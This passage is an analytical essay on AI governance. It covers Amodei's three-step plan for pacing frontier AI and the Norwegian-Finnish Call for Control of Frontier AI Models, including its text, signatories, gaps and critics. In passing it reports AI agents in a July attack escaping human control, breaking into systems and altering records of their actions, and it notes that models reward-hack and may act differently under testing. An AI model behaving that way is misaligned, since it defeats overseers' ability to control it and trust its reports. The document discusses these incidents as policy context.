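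That support could be an exemption from antitrust law, which would let companies negotiate a limit without risking prosecution. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The usual worry about such exemptions is that companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop products can also discuss prices, or how to keep newcomers out. A government could avoid this problem by setting the limit itself, so that companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal. But the second step would then depend on the legislators whose slowness Amodei had complained about in June.

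A limit on the pace of AI development also needs a unit of measurement. The amount of computation used for training is an obvious choice because it is comparatively easy to count. Anthropic's legislative framework starts with computation thresholds, but The Decoder reports that the company eventually wants to replace them with capability thresholds, since dangerous models will probably need less and less computation. A limit on computation alone would therefore become looser over time. Capability is more directly related to danger but much harder to measure, especially if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

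### Step three: coordination with authoritarian states

The third step is the least detailed, and Amodei says it may be among the hardest. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei later names China and says the United States should keep its export controls on the country while it negotiates.

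This step must answer an objection that Amodei himself raised in January, that democracies will lose their lead if they slow down and China does not. He replies in part that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the November version in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. The argument supports a short slowdown better than a long one, because a long enough delay would use up the lead.

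The same reply makes a deal with China harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while America keeps its lead and its export controls. Chinese negotiators could reasonably see that as a request to formally accept second place. The controls might be useful in bargaining, but only if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange for something, and Amodei wants to keep them in place.

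*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about regulation within countries than about restraint between them. It is fairly pessimistic about both, but says political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. Some opponents of a global pause instead fear that any institution strong enough to enforce one everywhere would itself be dangerous.

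### How other developers responded

The heads of Anthropic's main rivals endorsed the essay within hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". Elon Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed, according to Trent.

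Altman's reply is more useful than Musk's because he made a specific promise that outsiders can check, although it covered only the first step. Musk promised nothing, and after signing the 2023 letter calling for a pause, he went on to build a frontier AI company. Agreeing with the principle was easy, since it obliged nobody to slow down first. President Trump rejected pacing almost at once, and Grech observed on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it in public since.

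### The forecast and the value of extra time

The botnet forecast is the weakest part of the argument. Taking over the internet would be much harder than the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents would have to break into very different systems, outlast defenders trying to remove them, and keep working after their developer had shut down the computers they started on. Amodei does not explain why the necessary progress should take six to twelve months rather than three years.

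Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta who works on tests of AI hacking skills, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that frontier agents can already discover and exploit vulnerabilities in real-world software. She wrote that without appropriate safeguards, this could enable large-scale cyberattacks. Her comment supports Amodei's claim about capability, but it does not show that agents would launch such an attack unasked, or that it would spread across the whole internet.

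Few critics have answered the forecast on technical grounds. Six days after the essay, Sharp (2026) wrote in *Some of All Fears* that anxiety about AI was rational but that the previous ten days of conversation had been "absurd and irresponsible". That may be a fair judgement of the public mood, but it doesn't address how capable the next generation of agents will be. Nobody can test the forecast yet, because the period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027. Even then, a year without incidents would not refute him, because he predicted only what agents could do.

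The case for pacing does not depend on the forecast being right. If the danger is three years away, developers have more time to prepare, but also a stronger incentive to put off the work. The case does depend on its first premise, that AI is speeding up AI research, and the outside evidence for that is mixed. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. Amodei was noticeably more confident in September, when he wrote of "drastically faster" progress. But METR also thought the July models may already have passed an early-warning threshold, which suggests that he was not inventing the trend.

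Critics of the third premise come from two directions. Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports slowing down, thinks Amodei asks for too little. He says Amodei has to assume that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he argues that if the problems with much more capable AI go well beyond those, a year or two of extra work would help but not be enough, and a plan that ends with companies building such systems anyway would still be reckless.

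The other criticism follows from Amodei's own comparison with bacteria. If researchers could learn almost nothing about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may learn just as little about future models by studying those of 2026. Amodei would presumably answer that current models now deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can observe the relevant behaviour and test remedies. This is plausible for reward hacking and for attacks like the one in July. It is less convincing for failures that appear only when a model is good enough to hide them, and the July agents had already begun to alter the records of what they did.

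## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models: text and signatories

Within days of Amodei's essay, Jonas Gahr Støre was contacting other leaders about how governments should respond. In a 16 September interview (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, Digi.no, 2026), he said it was striking that the heads of three of the biggest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own businesses. He added that governments would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. The Norwegian news site listed Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the executives who had spoken out.

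### A week of telephone calls

The idea of a joint appeal came up around 14 September at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, Finland, where the official subject was the Arctic. Støre and Alexander Stubb agreed to lead it. According to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), a week of hectic phone calls to countries around the world followed. The two leaders wanted as many signatories as possible in time for the high-level week of the United Nations General Assembly, when heads of state and government gather in New York.

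*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), reports that Støre recruited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message. By Støre's account, Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Støre also spoke to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who welcomed the plan.

Stubb and Støre, who initiated the call, described its aim slightly differently. Stubb said the world could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he preferred cooperation. In the Finnish version of his statement, the last option is to "withdraw". In the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Støre said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people stay in control of them.

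Seven days is very little time to produce an international text, even a non-binding one. The President of Finland published the result on 21 September. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models has fewer than 250 words, excluding the signatures.

### The diagnosis

The text opens with the benefits of AI for people's lives, science and the economy. The signatories then say the rapid development of frontier models poses "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". This language is milder than that of some earlier warnings, and the Call uses neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". The governments at Bletchley Park had warned of catastrophic harm. According to the Finnish press release, Guterres counts uncontrolled AI among three existential risks to humanity, alongside the climate and inequality crises.

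The call's evidence takes up two sentences. One summarises the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's agents showed in July. The other reports a warning from "leading scientists and executives" that AI could develop faster than people can manage the risks. The signatories attribute this warning to others, although they clearly take it seriously, and none of their three demands limits the speed of development. At least one signatory had gone further in public. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for pacing five days before the launch, according to the headline of Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

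The signatories conclude that industry, governments and society "must act now", but without "widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That condition repeats the main concern of the Paris and New Delhi summits. It also made the text easier to sign for countries such as Kenya and South Africa, which could lose out if tighter control left only rich countries with the best models.

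### Human control and international law

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models has as its central principle that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It does not explain how the three terms differ. On an ordinary reading, people direct a system when they decide what it should do, oversee it when they can see what it is doing, and control it when they can change or stop its behaviour. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped human direction, oversight and control for a time.

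The word "remain" is therefore optimistic, since it implies that the systems are under control now. The principle also doesn't specify which humans should be in charge. A model that obeys its developer perfectly is under human control, even if no government or court can influence what the developer does with it.

The signatories add that AI must be "developed and used in line with international law". This restates obligations governments already have and gives them no new power over developers. It matters most for the use of AI in war or surveillance, where humanitarian and human rights law set limits. International law has much less bearing on how a private company trains a model, and most treaties place duties on states, which then have to regulate companies through national law.

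### What the signatories want from companies

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models says companies should develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Companies usually write their own safety protocols. Taken literally, this wording asks them to make testing compulsory for their own staff, under a rule they could later change.

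The passage on governments does not mention testing laws, so if the signatories meant that governments should impose the tests, they addressed the demand to the wrong party. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), an article for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reports that Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, argued on the day of the launch that AI needs stronger regulation. The text he was defending does not ask for stronger regulation.

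Companies had already promised much of what this demand asks for in Seoul in 2024. The Call mainly adds a firmer role for outsiders, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". It is weaker in one respect, because unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not say what should happen when a model proves too dangerous.

Officials described the demand as stronger than it is. Støre told the news agency NTB that companies needed internal controls and inspections, and the ability to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm. The text does not mention stopping development. The Finnish press release adds independent auditing, which is also missing from the English text. An auditor would check whether a company follows its own rules, while an evaluator might examine only the model.

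The word "pre-deployment" is also a problem. If deployment means release to the public, a company could use a powerful model internally for months before having to test it, and the rule would not have prevented the July attack.

### What they want from governments

The Call asks governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate common standards". As the word "further" implies, this work has already begun, for example in the network of national AI safety institutes. A government could therefore arguably meet the request by carrying on as before.

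"Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" is the idea with the most obvious practical use. A common reporting channel might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect their investigations sooner in July. But the signatories do not specify who would report to whom. Companies could report to governments, governments could inform each other, or both could publish what they know. Only the first would give governments information they do not already have.

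The Call also asks governments to "ensure" that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. "Ensure" is the strongest verb in the three demands, and this task is the most expensive. Testing frontier models takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, large amounts of computing power, and cooperation from developers. Few governments could build such capacity alone. The signatories did not offer to share theirs, and they committed no money for training or other support.

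### What they want from UN member states

The last demand has the most ambitious subject, but it is also the most cautiously worded. The Call asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution", which would allow a state to consider the idea and then reject it.

The institution would be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Enabling verification is weaker than carrying it out, and could mean developing methods or training inspectors while national authorities do the checking. The institution could call states to a meeting, but the text gives it no power to order a company or a country to stop. If "crossed" has its usual meaning, the meeting would also take place only after somebody had built the model.

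Translations and summaries of the call dropped these cautious verbs. Stubb's statement in the Finnish press release leaves out "explore" and encourages UN members to take steps so that such institutions exist. A fact box that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen took from NTB changes the meaning more. It says the institution would summon states that cross the limits, whereas in the English text a model's capability crosses a threshold, and the states that meet need not have done anything wrong. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) refers to "agreed-upon thresholds" and a body that would "verify compliance", although nobody has agreed on any thresholds and there are no rules to comply with.

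Støre compared the idea to nuclear technology, which can produce electricity or weapons and which led governments to create the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Carney's own idea is a worldwide body for "technology stability", which would have a part in deciding what AI developers may do. The Call does not include either design.

### Missing definitions and missing machinery

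The signatories define none of the terms on which their demands depend:

- **Frontier model.** They give no measure of computation or capability, so a company could not tell from the text whether its model is covered. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.
- **Qualified evaluator.** The qualification could be technical skill, financial independence, a government licence or some combination. Accenture and METR would do well on different versions of this test.
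- **Sufficient access.** Access could mean a few weeks with a finished model, or a desk in the building and permission to read internal messages. If the company decides what is sufficient, the word adds little.
- **Serious safety incident.** A definition based on damage might exclude the July attack, which did little. A definition based on behaviour would include it, and probably many smaller cases that companies now keep to themselves.
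- **Capability threshold.** The signatories name no dangerous ability, no level, no test and nobody to carry one out.

The Call also has no deadline, budget, secretariat or sanctions. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it has no plan for a next meeting. When NTB asked Støre who would take the matter forward, he did not want to decide yet whether it belonged at the UN or in regional bodies. He pointed out that the G7, which France was chairing, was working on ideas, and that any agreement there would include the United States.

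Norwegian radio asked Micaelsen what an appeal would change. He acknowledged that the question was fair, then argued that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available when a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. This claim is modest and reasonable, since a small country cannot regulate a Californian laboratory by itself but can try to assemble a group whose markets and votes give it more influence.

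There is also an argument for leaving out the detail. Governments can spend months defining a single term, and a longer text would probably have had fewer signatories by 21 September. But the detail may not be added later. The ministers in Seoul also postponed setting thresholds, and the next summit dropped them.

### The 22 launch signatories

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland had two signatories, its president and its prime minister.

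| Region | Signatories and their offices |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister of Norway; Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo, president and prime minister of Finland; Mette Frederiksen, prime minister of Denmark; Kristrún Frostadóttir, prime minister of Iceland; Kristen Michal, prime minister of Estonia; Edgars Rinkēvičs, president of Latvia |
| Rest of Europe | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission; Friedrich Merz, chancellor of Germany; Micheál Martin, prime minister of Ireland; Rob Jetten, prime minister of the Netherlands; Pedro Sánchez, prime minister of Spain; Maia Sandu, president of Moldova |
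| Middle East, Türkiye and Central Asia | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani, foreign minister of Bahrain; Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy prime minister and foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates; Hakan Fidan, foreign minister of Türkiye; Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, president of Kazakhstan |
| Africa | William Ruto, president of Kenya; Cyril Ramaphosa, president of South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific | Anthony Albanese, prime minister of Australia; Lawrence Wong, prime minister of Singapore |
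| North America | Mark Carney, prime minister of Canada |

The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries, while the other countries' signatories were presidents or heads of government. Those offices carry different powers. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The president leads foreign policy together with the government, but the prime minister runs the government that would have to propose any new law, so the second signature adds some weight. Latvia's only signatory was its president, whose role is largely ceremonial.

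The signatories are more varied than those of a typical Western initiative, but northern Europe is still heavily represented. They include every Nordic country except Sweden, and no Latin American countries. Only half of the 20 had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the first and most safety-focused of the summit declarations, and Norway and Finland had not. The Call therefore brought some governments that had played little part in that declaration into the debate on frontier risks.

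### Influence over developers

Von der Leyen has more direct power over frontier companies than any other signatory. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which apply to American and Chinese developers when they offer their models in the EU. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Her signature does not commit the EU's 27 member states, only eight of which signed at the launch.

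A few other signatories have narrower influence. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of Google and Meta, so its data protection authority is their main privacy regulator in the EU. The Netherlands licenses exports by ASML, which makes the machines that chip manufacturers use to produce the most advanced AI processors. These powers cover personal data and hardware, so neither government could use them to order a safety test.

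Canada has Cohere and the Emirates have G42, but neither company competes at the level of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Mistral, the best-known European developer, is based in France, which did not sign at the launch.

Some European governments would like to build frontier models as well as regulate them. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports an agreement to create a European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture with initial funding of more than a billion euros, to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The sum is small for this industry, though large for a European research project. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest about as much over five years in outside evaluation and related work. If the lab succeeds, the governments behind it will have a commercial interest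 in how strict the standards are.

### Later additions and absentees

The text stayed open for other leaders to endorse, and the reported number of countries rose during the week. When the Dutch government published the Call on 22 September, the list had 21 national signatories from 20 countries, since two were from Finland. Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission. One more country may have joined overnight, or somebody may have counted names instead of countries. By 25 September there were 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report. That is the latest count, and there is no sign that any government withdrew.

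The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and South Korea were absent at the launch. India and Japan do not appear to have given a reason. India had hosted the New Delhi summit seven months earlier, where the declaration favoured voluntary, industry-led measures. Demanding mandatory tests would have been a change of course, which may be why India stayed away, though this is only a guess.

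Carney decided quickly to sign, but a government with a large AI industry or several ministries to consult might need more than a week. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warns against mistaking France's missing signature for opposition. When the article appeared on 23 September, France had not yet signed, and its minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented.

France was engaged on the issue while Støre was collecting signatures. President Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney on the French islands of Saint Pierre and Miquelon, off Newfoundland, and his government was pressing the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. France may have preferred not to join another government's initiative while preparing its own. According to some accounts, France signed after the launch, but it is unclear whether it had joined by 25 September. In November,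 France issued the Paris Call, whose five other signatories had all been among the first to sign the Norwegian and Finnish text.

Britain also had a competing plan. In the week of the launch, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

The absence of the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced developers, matters more, and Støre accepted that progress would depend heavily on them. A week after the launch, the headline and summary of The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasted the American government, which saw no need for global controls, with the Chinese government, which did not oppose oversight within the UN. When NTB asked what chance the initiative had against leaders such as Donald Trump, who had rejected further regulation, Støre said that new challenges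 like this are never easy, but "one cannot begin by giving up".

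## What the Call shares with the essay and what it leaves out

Amodei's essay probably helped bring about the Call, but little of what the signatories asked for came from it. The evidence for its influence is mostly an interview that Støre gave while he was still recruiting other leaders, and comparing the two texts weakens that case.

### Citation and timing

The Call cites nobody. Its phrase "leading scientists and executives" would fit hundreds of people, and the "recently launched initiatives" it welcomes could include Amodei's plan, Altman's promise to admit evaluators, or something a government had started. The missing citation is only weak evidence that the essay didn't influence the Call, because political declarations seldom credit individuals, and leaders hoping for signatures from Turkey, Kenya and Singapore could hardly endorse an American company.

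The Call came out nine days after the essay, but Støre and Stubb were discussing a joint appeal by around 14 September, only two days after Amodei published. By then the story involved more than one executive. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. The story reached Norway the next morning through the national broadcaster, NRK, whose article *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga* (Kræmer and Rønning, 2026) reported that Norwegian experts supported the executives.

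Two earlier alarms, the July attack on Hugging Face and the staff letter, did not lead to a comparable appeal from heads of government in August. The essay may have prompted the Call, but the political calendar could also explain the timing, since August is a quiet month in politics and the UN General Assembly, an obvious place to launch an appeal, meets in September.

The essay also came at the end of an eventful week. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins its account on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Nine days later, his post had 172 million views. The dates alone cannot separate the effect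 of Amodei's essay from that of Coxon's resignation.

### What Støre and Stubb said

Støre spoke to the Norwegian news agency NTB, and Digi.no published the interview on the morning of 16 September. He compared the three American AI executives to arms makers losing control of their products, and said he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about how they should respond politically.

Støre's statement is good evidence because he made it while the phone calls were under way and before the Call was public. He was describing what he was doing at the time and had no finished text to explain or defend. He also connected the executives' warnings to his calls without any prompting that appears in the article.

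This is not evidence that Støre had read the essay, which neither he nor the article mentions. The reporter, not Støre, names Amodei, Altman and Musk and states most directly that the debate made Støre pick up the phone. The article quotes the warning by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and mentions the staff letter before it names any of the three.

Even so, Støre's argument depended on there being three executives, and there were three largely because of the essay, since Musk and Altman had both spoken up in reply to Amodei. One chief executive's warning is easy to dismiss as an eccentricity or a sales pitch, but a prime minister has more reason to call his colleagues when two fierce competitors publicly agree with it on the same day. The essay probably influenced Støre indirectly, even if he never read it.

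The press release from the President of the Republic of Finland supports the same reading. It says that researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies had warned "in recent weeks" about the direction of their own companies. This is more specific than the Call, which does not say whose models the executives meant. The release does not name Amodei either.

Stubb's own comments fit the essay less well. In the Norwegian version that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quote, he prefers cooperation to slowing development. Amodei wants cooperation because he thinks companies and countries cannot slow down safely without it. Someone who had understood the essay's argument would probably not present cooperation and slowing down as alternatives.

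Among the other signatories, Ursula von der Leyen came closest to the essay when she called for pacing on 16 September. She may have taken the word from Amodei, who had taken it from the staff letter. In August, thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* already described a wide discussion of when pacing would be prudent. No signatory seems to have publicly credited the essay as a reason for signing.

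### The two texts compared

The table compares the Call with Amodei's three-step plan. Where he set out a position in a different essay, the table gives the month.

| Subject | Amodei | The Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Permanently embedded, with employee-like access to training as well as finished models | "Qualified evaluators" with "sufficient access to assess risks" |
| Testing | Evaluators help assess alignment; compulsory tests before release (June) | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" within companies' own safety protocols |
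| Incident reporting | By the embedded evaluators | Shared reporting, encouraged by governments and regional organisations |
| Common standards | Agreed by companies in democratic countries | Developed by governments and regional organisations, and perhaps later by an international institution |
| Limits on pace | Yes, in the second step | None |
| Order of coordination | One company, then democracies, then authoritarian states | All UN member states |
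| Export controls | Keep them on China while negotiating (November) | Not mentioned |
| Access for poorer countries | Not in the three steps | A condition of any action, and a task for governments |
| International law | Not in the three steps | Applies to both development and use |

The first four rows show overlap between the Call and the essay, and in one place the wording is close. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The signatories report a warning from scientists and executives that the pace of development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". Given that attribution, they may well have had his sentence in mind, or a newspaper's summary of it. But people have said much the same about new technologies for decades, so a drafter could easily have written it independently.

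The Call and the essay both address outside evaluators' access to AI companies. Outside evaluation was already a familiar idea in September 2026, but Amodei's essay had just made that access a news story. The Call addresses it in a phrase about "sufficient access", but leaves out the distinctive parts of Amodei's proposal, which would give evaluators a permanent place inside the company and a view of how it trains its models.

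The plans differ most in principle on the order of coordination. Amodei says his steps need not happen strictly in order, but democracies still form the core of his plan. The Decoder noticed the same structure in his June essay, in which like-minded democracies would protect themselves from autocracies through supply chains and export controls. Anthropic takes the same position. Its *2028 AI leadership* says democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and credits American export controls with helping to defend their lead in computing power.

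The Call could not have included this part of the essay without losing some of its signatories. They include the leaders or foreign ministers of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is a democracy by the usual measures. These governments would belong in the third step of Amodei's scheme, but they are founding members of the Call. Under the Call, the whole United Nations, including China, is supposed to discuss a new institution.

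The last two rows of the table also reflect who signed the Call. Amodei writes mainly for Americans and treats the distribution of AI between rich and poor countries as a separate subject from how fast frontier AI should advance. That separation is defensible in an essay about speed, but it would have been a poor basis for an appeal to all UN members.

### The missing limit on pace

None of the Call's three demands would limit how fast anybody develops AI. The Call has no counterpart to Amodei's central sentence, "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

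Støre's accompanying statement about a pace that lets people stay in control came closer. He had evidently considered the idea, but it was not included in the Call as a demand. The signatories may have wanted to avoid a dispute over how to measure the pace, or some governments may have feared that a slowdown would lock in the current ranking of countries. With a week to collect signatures, the drafters may also have been tempted to drop whatever anyone disliked. There is no public record of the drafting to confirm any of these explanations.

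One could reasonably defend the Call as laying the groundwork for pacing. Limits need evaluators to check them, so governments that secure access now could agree on limits later. A compulsory test would also delay a release by at least as long as the test lasts. But like the tests Amodei proposed in June, such a delay would do little to slow the work inside a laboratory.

Some of the reaction blurred this difference. Three days after the launch, Aguirre (2026) responded to world leaders at the UN in *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He welcomed calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" and added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. The Call's demands include coordination and capacity-building, but not pacing.

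### Other sources for the demands

Most of the Call's content resembles earlier material in the summit texts from Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A diplomat could have compiled nearly all of the Call from those texts without reading anything by Amodei.

If Amodei's writing did supply the demand for testing, it more likely came from his June essay than his September one. The June essay proposed compulsory tests and a government power to block a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that pre-release testing and chip export controls have "common-sense appeal across the political spectrum". The signatories took up testing but not export controls. But Amodei did not invent compulsory testing, and the Call omits the government veto that gave his proposal its force.

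The third demand looks more like a criticism of Amodei's plan than like the plan itself. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to his June essay, agreed with him about the scale of the danger but argued that a single coalition of democracies could not govern it. It proposed a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI, to begin before the next major leap in capability, and a broadly legitimate body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The Call also relies on the UN, standards and verification, but it gives its institution no power to restrict anything. There is no sign that its drafters had read the reply. The resemblance mainly shows that people who start from the UN tend to make similar proposals.

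The staff letter and the warnings from Hubinger and Coxon probably influenced the mood around the Call more than its demands. The Call includes neither the letter's request for tools to slow the frontier nor Amodei's limits. Coxon and Hubinger had also described the danger in much starker terms than the signatories were willing to use. But governments that wanted to cite "scientists" as well as executives had plenty of recent examples.

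The July attack is another reason for the resemblance. The Call and the essay both respond to it and appeared within the same fortnight, so they would resemble each other even if each was written without knowledge of the other. According to the summary of Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), AI became a major topic at the General Assembly after warnings from company insiders and incidents in which AI escaped human control.

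The essay and the endorsements it drew probably persuaded Støre that the time was right for the Call, and made it easier for other leaders to agree within a week. The essay may also have influenced the wording of the sentence about pace and the phrase about evaluators' access, but it is unlikely to have influenced the wording elsewhere. Describing the Call as "inspired by Amodei's essay" is fair if "inspired" means that the essay prompted it, but wrong if it means that the Call's policy came from the essay.

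### Whether a developer should set the agenda

Two days after the launch, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to "establish common standards" for testing. He had published his essay on his own website eleven days earlier.

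In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that governments should not give it to Amodei. He grants that Amodei is sincere and that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but disputes who should decide. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He concludes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

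On this view, the plan suits Anthropic at every step. A legal requirement for embedded evaluators would make rivals do what Anthropic had already chosen to do. Limits on the pace of development would hold competitors back while Anthropic was ahead. Export controls weaken its Chinese rivals. Karpf expects the company to revise any proposal that gets in its way. Anthropic had given him some grounds for this in February, when it weakened its own pledge to pause.

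This danger is called regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. It can happen without bad faith, because officials who know little about a technology rely on the companies that build it, and those companies naturally recommend the methods they already use. Smaller rivals may then struggle to meet standards that the market leader finds easy.

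Karpf also sees capture among the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, while top engineers attract offers of eight or nine figures. He argues that evaluators paid similar salaries will have to get the money from people with a stake in Anthropic, while those paid a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen auditing the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. The comparison is harsh on METR, which has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, but the point about pay is sound, and evaluators' good intentions will not solve that problem.

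His alternative comes from Lina Khan, who led the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. She has argued that the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The attraction of this approach is that no developer gets to design it. It suits the ordinary harms of products already on sale better than the dangers in Amodei's essay, because liability usually comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Liability would also have been hard to apply to the July attack, since the models were not on sale in that form and did little measurable harm.

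Chinese state media made a cruder version of the charge. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which drew on interviews with Chinese analysts, attributed the calls to an "ulterior motive" of market dominance. It noted that the same companies were speeding up their work on computing power and new models and their preparations to list shares. The newspaper is not neutral, since Chinese developers would lose from a slowdown that left the Americans ahead, but its observation about the companies' conduct is fair. Letting Anthropic lead also has a practical drawback, because Beijing has an easy reason to stay out if it can present AI safety as an American company's business plan. An appeal from Norway, Kenya and Singapore is harder to dismiss in that way.

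People outside China were suspicious too. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's report on the Call links to another NRK article, whose headline says that doomsday prophecies benefit the AI companies. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had disagreed with the idea of a slowdown two days before the essay. Parekh agrees with Huang. But Nvidia sells chips to everyone in the race and has its own reasons to want it to continue. Nearly everyone who knows the industry well has a financial interest in either slowing down or continuing, so we can't tell who is right from their interests alone.

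### Amodei's replies

In the September essay Amodei mentions the charge of regulatory capture only in passing. He writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or capture, and that it has tried to put "prudence over profit". This answers the accusation with a claim about the company's character, which its critics dispute. The structure of his plan is a better answer, because Anthropic adopted the first step on its own before asking governments to make it compulsory. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is therefore too strong for the first step. It fits the second step better, because the companies would negotiate limits among themselves with government support.

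Amodei gives a fuller defence in the November sequel. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He admits a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

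The mechanism is plausible, and Altman's promise to match the evaluators within hours is a good example. Its drawback as a reply to Karpf is that if Anthropic does more good the further ahead it is, almost anything that helps the company also serves the mission, so an outsider can't tell which one motivates a decision. The claim about lost revenue would be the best evidence, because a sacrifice is hard to fake, but it needs figures that outsiders can check.

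A stronger argument for listening to Amodei doesn't depend on his character. People seldom make damaging statements about themselves unless they believe them, which is why courts sometimes accept such statements as evidence when they would reject other hearsay. A company that describes its own product as a possible danger to humanity invites regulation and may frighten customers. Støre's comparison with arms makers relies on this reasoning. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, used it too when he told the Security Council that the executives were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", and added that "we cannot ignore them because they are right".

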